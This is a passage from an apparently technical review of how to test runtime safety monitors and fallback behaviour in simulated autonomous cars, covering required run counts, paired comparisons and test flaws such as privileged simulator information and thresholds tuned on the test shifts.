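Other studies each cover one step of the chain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) computes a confidence score from weather, road type and speed while a simulated car drives, but does not specify what the car should do when the score is low. Khanzada and colleagues used their replays to train a model that ranks actions by predicted outcome, and it ranked them better than a fixed order of preference. They then added a guard to stop the model from choosing actions that reduced the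 distance to other road users. The guard rejected every alternative to the expert's action, and they do not claim an improvement in closed-loop safety.

### How many runs the test needs

If a car fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.01:

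$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The car therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. Testing five shift factors singly and in pairs requires 5 + 10 = 15 test conditions, so one policy needs 15 × 299 = 4,485 runs. By the same calculation, the perfect score that Mallak and Maalouf measured over 100 episodes on familiar roads is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

Even a good car will probably fail a test that allows no failures. To have a 90% chance of passing all 4,485 runs, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 43,000. Engineers can plan for this by allowing one failure per cell, which raises the requirement to 473 runs per cell. The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in all 15 cells, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would pass by chance. To claim 95% confidence for all the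 cells together, engineers would need 568 failure-free runs in each, or 8,520 in total.

Comparing two policies takes far fewer runs if engineers test both on the same scenes. Suppose a policy that uses a single response fails in 3% of runs, and one that chooses its response by the identified cause fails in 2%. With separate scenes for each policy, engineers need about 3,800 runs per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the same scenes for both, they need only about 1,100 scenes if choosing by cause prevents a failure in 1.2% of them and causes a new one in 0.2%.

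Tsai and Hariri tested every system with the same traffic and faults. With 108 runs per system, the 95% interval for each completion rate extends about nine percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish 44% from 73% but not from 48%.

All these figures assume independent runs. The 108 runs used three random seeds and three layouts, so they probably provide less information than 108 unrelated drives. Khanzada and colleagues count each scene as one unit, however many actions they try in it. By that standard, 299 repeats at one wet junction are strong evidence about that junction but weak evidence about wet junctions in general.

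### How such a test can mislead

Some flaws in testing make a fallback look safer than it is. They can also distort the measured value of knowing an alarm's cause, because a fallback that never fails in tests works equally well for every alarm.

| Flaw | Likely effect on the comparison | Sign of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback has privileged information | One response seems enough for every cause | Its results stay the same when engineers add fog or block the camera |
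| The simulated driver is always ready | Handover looks best for every cause | Every takeover takes the same time and none fails |
| Rain does not reduce grip | Slowing down in rain seems to bring little benefit | The car stops in the same distance on wet and dry roads |
| Engineers tuned the thresholds on the test shifts | The monitor seems ready for unforeseen shifts | Detection drops when they leave one factor out of the tuning |
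| The run ends when the car stops | Stopping looks harmless | No stopped car is ever hit from behind |

Privileged information is common in CARLA studies, including the 2021 one in which the simulator's autopilot took over after every alarm. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% fewer collisions when a planner that follows explicit traffic rules can take over from a learned one. In the test scenes, vehicles, some of them emergency vehicles, ran a red light. The rule-based planner took object positions from the learned network, but the simulator supplied exact speeds, lane assignments and map data, and identified the emergency vehicles. The result supports switching planners, but a real car would have to recognise emergency vehicles itself, so the reduction would probably be smaller on real roads.

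A braking test in the simulator takes minutes and can reveal that the simulator doesn't model grip before anyone runs thousands of scenes. The driver model needs more work. It should draw takeover times from a wide distribution, include drivers who never respond, and simulate unsteady steering for a while after the handover.

A threshold tuned on the tested shift is harder to spot, because the test may use different images of that shift. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors for image classifiers on nine threats, such as blur, new classes and deliberate attacks, and varied the data used to set the threshold. Monitors did best when the tuning data combined normal images with examples of the threat in the test. Without those examples, they could not be expected to do as well, and adding examples of the other eight threats was no better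 overall than tuning on normal images alone.

Engineers can tune a rain alarm on recordings of rain if they test it on different recordings, because the alarm is meant to detect rain. A general alarm has to catch shifts that nobody foresaw, so engineers should tune it on all factors but one, test it on the remaining factor, and repeat this for each factor.
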